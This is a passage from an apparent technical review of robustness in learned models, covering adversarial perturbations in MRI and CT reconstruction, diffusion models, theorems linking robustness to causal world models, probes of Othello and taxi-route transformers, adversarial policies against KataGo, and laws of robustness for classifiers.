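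In Genzel and colleagues' experiments, however, a perturbation found for the network ItNet also affected total variation. At the highest noise level, the networks' images contained false ellipses, and the same ellipses appeared when the researchers applied total variation to ItNet's perturbed measurements. The perturbation had in effect added an ellipse to the measurements, which ItNet then reconstructed. At least part of these networks' sensitivity therefore came from the reconstruction problem itself. Perturbations found for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

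Training noise explains some of the rest. Researchers usually make training data by computing a reference image from a complete scan and then deleting part of that scan. The remaining measurements agree perfectly with the reference image, which never happens in practice. Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. When they left it out, ItNet's error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, and a U-Net for CT amplified distortions that were barely visible in its input. The forward model and the architecture were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the network was trained, as with Nakkiran's black and white pictures.

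Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier study by Antun and colleagues had not been trained with noise. This can't fully explain the instability, because Antun and colleagues say that AUTOMAP's training data contained noise, and AUTOMAP was among the least stable networks they tested. Random noise in training may help some architectures much more than others. Genzel and colleagues don't claim that every network is stable.

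The choice of λ also affects the comparison. In the ellipse experiments, Genzel and colleagues used the test images to help choose a nearly ideal λ for total variation at each noise level. A hospital couldn't do that, so their comparison, if anything, favors the knowledge-based method.

The choice of which frequencies to measure also affects the reconstruction. Most of Genzel and colleagues' MRI tests sampled frequencies along lines radiating from the centre. When they switched to parallel lines, as in a public competition on the same knee data, both total variation and a Tiramisu network produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the scan now included 23% of the frequencies instead of 17%. With this pattern, some visible changes to the image barely change the measurements, so every method has difficulty reconstructing them.

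Reconstruction may also be easier to stabilise than classification, because an image can change gradually with the measurements, while a classifier's label must change abruptly at some point. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and attacked the combination. The classifier's answers changed even though people could still recognise the digits, and this happened whether a network or total variation had reconstructed the image. A hospital that used stable reconstructions for automated diagnosis could therefore still get unstable diagnoses.

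### Changes of scanner and anatomy

Darestani and colleagues also tested three kinds of distribution shift. First, they tuned or trained every method on one collection of knee scans and tested it on another from Stanford, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. Second, they tuned or trained the methods on knees and tested them on brains, and vice versa. Third, they used a fifth method, another trained network, to pick the 100 hardest of 995 images and tested the original four methods on those.

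All four methods got worse by similar amounts. Sparse regularisation has no training set, but someone has to tune λ on some set of scans, and a value that suits knees may not suit brains. Still, it's surprising that one poorly chosen number should degrade reconstructions about as much as millions of weights fitted to the wrong anatomy, and Darestani and colleagues were surprised too. Methods that were better on familiar images generally stayed better on unfamiliar ones.

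The average scores don't show some failures specific to networks. VarNet performed poorly on the Stanford scans until the researchers adjusted the scans' resolution by hand. U-net and VarNet networks trained on knee images left artefacts from the missing measurements in some brain images. Sparse regularisation left similar artefacts with or without a shift.

The result for small details is evidence against Antun and colleagues' concern. On 22 knee images with marked injuries or disease, VarNet reproduced the affected regions most accurately, followed by U-net, ConvDecoder and sparse regularisation, the same order as for whole images. A hand-written rule that favours simple images can remove a small tear as easily as a learned one can.

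### Recent tests and diffusion models

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) say that researchers have not reached a consensus on whether learned or classical methods are more stable, but they think most of the evidence favours the classical methods. They attacked existing U-Net and VarNet networks on knee and brain scans to produce a specific *hallucination*, a realistic detail in the output that is absent from the object. They searched for a perturbation that would add a short white line to the centre of the reconstruction and leave everything else unchanged.

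They measured the effect with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Simple reconstructions made without a network from the original and perturbed measurements had an average similarity of 1.00 to two decimal places. For multi-coil brain scans, the U-Net's two outputs averaged 0.68, and false structures often spread far beyond the intended line. VarNet was less affected, averaging 0.98 for brains and 0.93 for knees.

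Buğday and colleagues expected classical methods to be stable on theoretical grounds and did not search for perturbations against one, so their results can't show whether learned or classical methods are more robust. They did test whether total variation could help detect attacks, by measuring how far the network's image differed from the total-variation image of the same scan. The differences for attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, so a hospital couldn't detect these hallucinations just by running the older method alongside the network and comparing whole-image scores.

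Much of the newer work uses *diffusion models*, networks that learn what images look like by learning to remove noise from them. *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* (2025) describes how they work in MRI. Training needs only images, not measurements. The forward model is used during reconstruction, when the program combines the network's denoising with steps that enforce agreement with the scan. In principle, one network can then work with many sampling patterns, which would avoid the trouble Ell 50 had with extra measurements. The same paper warns that performance depends strongly on settings that someone has to choose, as with λ.

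The stability of these models under small measurement errors has some theoretical support. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that, for one widely used diffusion method, the distribution of likely images shifts by an amount that scales with the measurement error. A few grossly wrong measurements can still cause large errors in the result.

Experiments on diffusion models have looked mainly at distribution shift, and larger networks are not reliably more robust to it. Glaszner and Zach (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found that their smallest model was almost as accurate as a much larger one on familiar scans and considerably more robust on unfamiliar ones. Models trained on ordinary photographs outperformed models trained on medical images when the scans were unlike the medical training data. *PaDIS-MRI* (2025) reports that a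 model trained on small patches from as few as 25 scans coped better with a change of image contrast than a leading model trained on whole images.

*Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares learned models with total variation, a hand-written description of images, after a move from ordinary knee scans to scans that suppress the signal from fat. A competing learned method, DJS, became worse on average than zero-filling, which treats the missing frequencies as zero. Some of its images remained plausible, but others had severe artefacts. The best of the paper's own models beat total variation by about 0.45 decibels, equivalent to roughly 5% less error, and two others matched it. Learned descriptions of images can therefore carry over to a new contrast about as well as a hand-written one, though some fail badly.

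### From simulated attacks to scanners

Darestani and colleagues describe a hospital scanner as a closed system, so an attacker is unlikely to tamper with its measurements. They still study worst-case perturbations because faulty coils, drifting magnets and moving patients also disturb the measurements. A successful attack shows that a harmful disturbance of a given size exists, but not how often a scanner will produce one.

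Antun and colleagues argue that harmful perturbations need not be rare. If all the perturbations close to a harmful one cause the same artefact, as their test with added noise suggests, the probability of encountering one is above zero. That probability could still be far too small to matter, and they acknowledge that estimating it may be very hard. Buğday and colleagues go further, saying that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, although their experiments used only perturbations found by a search. Genzel and colleagues did test random noise, and their networks withstood medium and high levels of it better than total variation did.

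Guan, Li and colleagues, in *A Further Analysis of Deep Instability in Image Reconstruction*, simulated three problems that occur in practice, rather than random noise or a worst-case disturbance: uneven brightness caused by the scanner's radio field, errors in the maps of what each receiving coil can detect, and a tumour of a kind absent from the training data. DAGAN was much more sensitive to all three than a conventional method whose description of images came from the same training scans. These tests are closer to hospital conditions than an optimised attack is, but they cover only one network, which had already blurred details badly in Antun and colleagues' tests.

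Researchers can also apply the worst-case search to the scanner's settings. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) searches for the most damaging errors in the choice of frequencies the scanner records, and trains the network to tolerate them. These errors are not meant to reproduce a specific malfunction exactly. In most of the experiments above, the scans were also partly simulated, because researchers started with complete measurements and deleted some in software. Measuring how often false or missing structures reach a radiologist requires examining images from scanners in everyday use.

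## Tests of whether a learned system has a model of its problem

A network may form a problem model in training because the model helps it give the right answers, so whether a particular network has one must be tested. Researchers have searched for problem models inside trained networks. They have also altered the problem and checked whether the outputs change as they would if the network had a problem model.

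### A theorem about adaptation

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect a link between problem models and robustness. It considers an agent (a person or a program) that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the average payoff of the best possible decision rule and that of its own. The paper proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which describes which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. A causal model is a problem model that also covers what happens when someone intervenes.

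The shifts in the theorem are interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random between several such changes. The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on. The switch turns the lamp on with an unknown probability p, which we want to find. We tell the agent that someone will use the switch with probability q and will otherwise disconnect the lamp. The lamp is on with probability qp, so the best guess is "on" whenever qp is above one half. If the agent's guess changes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The agent needs some equivalent of that number to change its guess at the right point.

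If the agent is optimal under every such shift, the recovered model is exact for all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a classifier but not of a robot. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it excludes a few finely tuned environments. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a treatment. To assess them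 well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem supports a limited version of the claim that learned models fail because they lack a problem model. A system without an adequate causal model must do badly under some shift in the set, but that shift may be large, so the theorem doesn't predict instability. It also applies whether people or a training procedure supplied the model. A failure doesn't prove that the model is missing, because a system can contain the right information and use it badly.

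The theorem also limits what can be learned from data alone. Examples from a single population can show that features and labels occur together, but generally not which causes the other. The correct predictions after a shift depend on the direction of causation. More examples from the same population don't reveal that direction, so the missing information has to come from interventions or assumptions.

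### From new environments to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that face new goals in an unchanging environment. These agents act step by step, and their actions do change the state of the environment. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals to be achieved in order. Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then anyone who can observe its choices can compute estimates of P with an error of at most

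√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if n is 11 and 0.07 if n is 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore encode more accurate world models.

The proof again relies on the agent's choices. For example, an action might open a stuck door with an unknown probability. We ask the agent to try it 100 times and to choose as its goal either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings". A competent agent switches its choice when k is near the typical number of openings, and this switch reveals the probability.

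For n = 1 the formula gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can be optimal without any world model, so this is not a weakness of the method. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell roughly as 1/√n.

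The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, and requires competence only at goals built from two different subgoals. In both versions, the agent's choices must contain the information in a world model, but the agent need not use that information to plan.

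### Two rules that fit the same data

The theorems apply to agents that are already competent. They can't be used to predict what training will produce in a particular case, and for most networks nobody can list all the rules that would fit the training data. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, constructed two problems small enough that these rules can be listed. They define a *false structure* as a rule that gives the right label for every training example but not for every possible input. They imagine a person learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from photographs in which every fire truck appears with a small blue line. The word could mean "fire truck", "blue line" or just "line", because all three meanings fit the photographs.

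In the first problem Thesing and colleagues used, each input consists of two numbers. The correct label depends only on the first number, which lies between 0.74 and 1. This range contains seven intervals whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. In every training input, the first number is at least 0.01 from the nearest border between intervals, so changing it by less than 0.01 never changes the correct label. In some training sets, the second number is 0.0001 when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0, so it also reveals the label. In the other sets it is always zero. They trained four networks with the same architecture and tested each with and without this clue.

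| Training examples | Clue in the second number | Rule the network learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Yes | False structure |
| 5,000 | Yes | False structure |
| 5,000 | No | Neither |
| 10,000 | No | Correct rule |

A network that relies on the clue is unstable. Changing the second number by 0.0001 flips its answer, although the correct label stays the same under changes a hundred times as large. Thesing and colleagues prove that a network with this architecture can follow the correct rule and remain stable under such changes, so the network was not too small. The clue was much easier to learn than the rule. Even without the clue, 5,000 examples were too few for the network to learn the rule, which fits on one line. Someone who knew the rule could have programmed it without any examples.

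The second problem uses pictures of 32 × 32 pixels with a light stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background. The network has to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The training pictures with vertical stripes were brighter than those with horizontal stripes by an amount too small to see. After training on 60 pictures, the network correctly labelled 100% of new pictures with nearly the same brightness difference. When Thesing and colleagues reversed the difference, the network labelled 0% correctly, although the pictures looked the same to a person.

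The network had learned something similar to the obvious rule, which is to add up all the pixel values and compare the total with 96, the total for a plain white stripe on black. When the brightness difference was smaller, the network's accuracy was 98.5% on pictures with the original difference and 0.6% on those with the reversed one, whereas the rule would have given exactly 100% and 0%. Thesing and colleagues could not determine exactly what the network had learned, even though they had designed the problem themselves.

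One conjecture is that false structures explain the instability of deep classifiers in general. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 look like a naturally occurring example. But Nakkiran's classifier of black and white pictures became unstable by fitting wrong labels, even though its data contained no planted clue, so false structures can't be the only cause.

### A board inside an Othello network

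Researchers can use a known board game to compare a network's internal state with the true state of the problem. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

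In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small *transformer*, the type of network used in most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that begin with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

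They then used *probes* to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict what is on a square from the network's activations, the numbers computed in its layers. The best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes worked badly, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they work too if they look for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Such a probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

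A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it, and a complicated probe might compute some of that information itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, where the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc just by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations in each layer.

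These edits are strong evidence that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to predict moves. Part of a problem model had therefore formed in training without anyone writing it down. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the result beyond one small network. It tested seven language models and, without labelled examples, matched their internal representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

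### What a decoded board leaves open

A complete problem model of Othello would need the rules for changing the board as well as its current state. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network doesn't always work out legal moves from the board. From about mid-game, it sometimes had the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be good enough. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses more than one method.

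*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This total was low early on but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The network's top prediction can be almost always legal even as this total grows, so a program that chose moves at random according to the network's probabilities would break the rules more often than the figure of 0.01% suggests.

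The choice of training games also affects the results. Li and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on championship games. They had about 140,000 of these, including some held out for testing. The network's top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of cases, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of squares. Cao and colleagues describe a later test of networks trained on the two kinds of games. The championship network sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

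This resembles instability, because a few legal changes to the input ruin the output. Neither network received the rules, so the absence of a written problem model can't explain the difference between them. The random games were more numerous and covered many positions that experts would avoid, and either of these could have mattered.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

Testing only the next move can miss an inconsistency like the championship network's. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no model of the board.

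They proposed two better tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, though that continuation may be many steps long. In the Connect 4 example, two different boards may allow the same moves until a column fills on one of them. The random program fails to tell any two boards apart.

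Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. They used the start and end points of real rides and computed routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. One version used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third used random walks. The transformers received only turn-by-turn directions, such as "east" and "north", and had to predict the next one.

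The networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, a probe could apparently decode the taxi's location, and they usually found the shortest route. But they did badly on the two new tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that would best explain a network's routes, it had streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' ability to find a valid route broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

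A conventional navigation program stores the map and searches it for a route. After a wrong turn it can search again from the new intersection, regardless of how the car got there. But it will direct drivers into a street that has closed since the map was last updated. The learned networks had trouble with detours even though the streets hadn't changed. A detour produced a sequence of turns unlike those in training, and the networks' response depended on the sequence as well as the location.

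The taxi networks and the Othello networks show why decoding a state is weak evidence for robustness. A probe can find the right location after nearly every ordinary journey even if the network behaves differently after two routes to the same intersection. To detect this, researchers have to compare the network's behaviour after both routes, including routes that rarely occur.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

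Even a consistent account of one task may not help with another. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's laws also explain the forces that produce those orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

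The researchers simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and gave the transformer the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable form should need only a few examples to learn this relationship.

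The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would reproduce its predictions, but the result looked nothing like Newton's law and differed across parts of the data. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but did not generalize.

They also developed a more general test, which works as follows for Othello:

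1. Assign every possible board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Train the network further on a small set of games labelled according to their final boards.
3. Check whether it gives the same label to different games that end on the same board.
4. Repeat this with many random assignments, and check that different boards usually get different labels in some of them.

A network that relies on the board when it learns something new should pass the test. The Othello networks instead tended to group games by their legal next moves, even when the boards differed. This qualifies Li and colleagues' result, because the board can be present in the activations, and even affect the predicted moves, without the network relying on it to learn a new task.

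The failure on forces is less conclusive about whether the network had a model of its original task. The simulation left out the attraction between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse around the sun, and a network could predict a planet's motion from its ellipse without representing forces. The test shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, which is only one possible problem model for that task, and the changing formulas suggest that it had not learned a single alternative law of force either. Vafa and colleagues did find that networks that did better on their general test also did better when trained for new tasks that depend on the underlying state.

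### Changes that should alter the answer

When researchers can't easily read a network's internal state, they can still test it by changing the problem in a way whose effect they know. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026), a review, describes such a test of *co-folding* networks, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a smaller molecule attached to it. The molecule was ATP, which is negatively charged and supplies energy in cells. The experimenters altered the protein so that charges that had attracted ATP would repel it, which should have stopped ATP from binding. The predicted position of ATP didn't change, and the network's stated confidence didn't fall substantially.

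The network's output stayed the same although the problem required a large change. Similarly, some of the MRI and CT networks erased details that Antun and colleagues had added. A test that rewards only stability would miss both failures.

Lu and Huang take the result as a sign that these networks interpolate between known structures and don't adequately capture the physics. Another possible reason is that such networks often learn only from molecules that bind, so their confidence concerns where a molecule sits if it binds, and they haven't been trained to predict whether it binds. But Lu and Huang cite other evidence that physical knowledge is missing. In an analysis of 3,766 designed proteins tested in the laboratory, adding physics-based scores to the networks' own scores improved predictions of which proteins would bind. Design tools also do worse on longer proteins, although the physics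 is the same.

### Changes that should make no difference

Arithmetic word problems allow the reverse test, because an experimenter can change the names or numbers without changing the method of solution. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this with school-level problems and found that language models scored lower when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. For example, when a counting problem mentioned that some of the fruit was smaller than average, some models subtracted the small fruit. These scores come from 2024 models and are not evidence about the reasoning models of 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering.

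The board game Go is a harder case for the view that a problem model prevents such failures. Programs such as KataGo contain the exact rules of Go as ordinary code and use them to look many moves ahead. They can't examine every continuation, so they rely on a learned network to judge positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human player. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human players have learned to win with the same strategy without a computer's help.

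KataGo's model of its problem included the complete and correct rules of Go. Its weakness was in its learned judgement of positions, and looking ahead with the correct rules did not make up for it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained the program on positions containing such rings, ran repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replaced the network with a different design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents defeated all of them, mostly with other versions of the same encirclement.

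## Theorems on why trained classifiers are sensitive

The failed attempts to repair Go programs raise the question of whether some instability is unavoidable. Several theorems address this question for classifiers, all in simplified settings. Different theorems trace the sensitivity to the number of inputs, the number of parameters, the training procedure, or the number of examples.

### Many small changes that add up

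The oldest argument concerns a linear classifier, which chooses a class according to whether the weighted sum of its inputs, the score, is above zero. Suppose it classifies colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it has 150,528 inputs, scaled from 0 to 1. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let an attacker change each input by 4/255, or four brightness steps. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the score the same way, and it rises by

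150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total effect averages zero with a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06. The effect of the aligned change is 388 times this standard deviation, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. This helps explain why random noise did so little harm in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments.

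*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that an attacker can raise a linear classifier's score by εmn, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The attacker shifts each input in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and no other attack with the same limit on each change can raise the score more. In one test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after the attack changed every pixel by 0.25. The same method works on deep networks if the attacker uses the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weights.

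Whether 23.6 is a large change depends on how far apart the scores of the two classes are, which the formula does not include. If photographs of the two classes differed by 0.1 in every input, always in the direction of the weight, their scores would differ by about 150, and the attack would not move a photograph's score even halfway from one class to the other. Adding pixels would increase both numbers in the same proportion. So the argument also requires the assumption that the difference between the classes grows more slowly with n than the effect of the attack.

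Most deep networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, with a kink wherever two regions meet. For the linear explanation to apply to such a network, a picture and its adversarial version must lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more kinks along the attack's direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the linear explanation for deep networks, although the gradient-sign attack still works on them.

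As the 2014 paper notes, a linear classifier can't stay constant around each training example and still give different examples different outputs. A large enough network with a hidden layer can, but ordinary training doesn't require it to.

### The cost of fitting noisy labels

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate sensitivity to the number of parameters. Take n training examples with d inputs each, scaled so that a typical example has a length of about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with variance σ². Now choose any function from a family with p parameters. If its average squared error on the training examples is below σ² by some margin ε, it must have fitted part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

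(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with a million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 7. Reducing it to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, whereas roughly 60,000 could be enough to fit the labels if smoothness were not required.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. The theorem assumes *isoperimetry*, which means that a function that changes slowly is almost constant over nearly all of the data. Precisely, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Such a function can't often be near both +1 and −1, so f is near at least one of them with probability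 below exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half the examples need that value, so the probability that f fits all n labels is around exp(−nd/L²). The probability that any function in a family of N fits them is at most N times as large, so the family probably contains no fit unless log N is at least nd/L². After rounding the parameters, a family with p of them is effectively finite, with log N close to p up to a logarithmic factor. Hence p must be at least nd/L², which gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

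The proof needs the noise, because without it a smooth function in the family might fit the data perfectly. It also needs a limit on the size of the weights, since Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) shows that the law holds for two-layer networks even with unlimited weights, if they use ReLU or another piecewise linear activation. Shmalo's proof works with the functions instead of their weights. Kinks in different places can't cancel each other, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can't contain a sharp kink, however large the weights that produced it.

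Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, obtains the same rate from a weaker form of concentration, as long as the number of parameters is not too large relative to the number of examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. According to Peter, its bound for general bounded data is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. This lowers the bound in the MNIST example from 7 to 0.24.

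Even a slope of 7 would not account for the adversarial examples found in practice. At that slope, moving the output from −1 to 1 takes a change of 2/7, or 29% of the length of a typical picture. The usual ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 changes a picture by about 2% of its length. The omitted constants also matter. Peter gives explicit constants, without optimizing them, and they put the proven bound for the MNIST example below 0.01. The law therefore shows how sensitivity scales with data and parameters, but gives little information about the sensitivity of a particular network.

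Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Other researchers had trained networks of different sizes to be robust on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached 95% near 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because pictures of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures. This gives a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters, which is roughly the right size, but such a wide range of dimensions makes agreement easier to get. They also cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST at just over 10, which would reduce the 7 to about 0.8.

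The law does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. This is consistent with Nakkiran's classifier of black and white pictures, which was robust early in training.

### A version for class labels

The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score can be misleading, because multiplying the score by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead measure the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They consider a finite family of classifiers and use the logarithm of its size, p, in place of the number of parameters. Suppose a classifier's error rate on the training data is lower, by a fixed margin, than the best rate any member of the family can achieve on new data. Then, under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, if p is at least the number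 of training examples n and the input dimension d is large, the average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). When p is about equal to n, this is 1/√d, or 0.04 for MNIST, up to constants.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and more accurate on new pictures. But a large size may not be enough to make a model stable. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model, with randomly chosen features, was not robust however many parameters it had.

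### Training that misses a robust network

The law of robustness concerns which functions a family contains, not which of them training will find. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in a setting where a robust network exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one of the same size.

A known result covers training that continues after every example is classified correctly. With the usual losses, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. In the limit, this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues build on this result by proving that, for suitable data, every network satisfying those conditions is fragile.

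A linear rule illustrates why small weights can be a bad sign. Suppose there are 2,500 examples, each with 10,000 values and length 100. Half are labelled +1 and half −1, and any two are orthogonal (the products of their corresponding values sum to zero). A robust network can have one neuron per example, which responds only to inputs close to that example and outputs its label. Changing the network's label for an example then requires changing the example by a length of about 25 or more.

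The linear rule with the smallest weights instead adds up all the examples, reversing the sign of those labelled −1, and divides by 10,000. It gives every example exactly the right score, +1 or −1. Subtracting 1/2,500 of the signed sum from a positive example changes the input by a length of 2 and lowers its score from 1 to 0. The change is small along each of the 2,500 examples, but the weights include all of them, so the effects add up. Any larger step in that direction flips the label, and the same step with the opposite sign works on the negative examples. Vardi and colleagues prove that trained two-layer networks, regardless of their width, also have an adversarial change shared across examples, with a length of the same order, √(d/m) for m examples in d dimensions.

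Their theorem requires nearly orthogonal examples, and fewer examples than inputs. It assumes an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and it covers robustness only at the training examples. In their experiments, the same change still flipped almost all the labels when there were many more examples than inputs.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar result without two of those restrictions. Their examples form clusters, each with one label, and only the centres of the clusters have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also covers new examples. The trained network classifies them accurately, but an adversarial change much smaller than the distance between clusters can change its classification. This adversarial change depends only on how the data are distributed, so it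 also works on other networks trained on the same kind of data, as many of Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples did. The result holds for networks of any width, so although a large network may be necessary for robustness under Bubeck and Sellke's assumptions, it doesn't lead ordinary training to a robust solution in this setting.

### Networks whose size is fixed in advance

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, make a broader claim. They say that training with a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. What this means depends on the order in which their theorem makes its choices:

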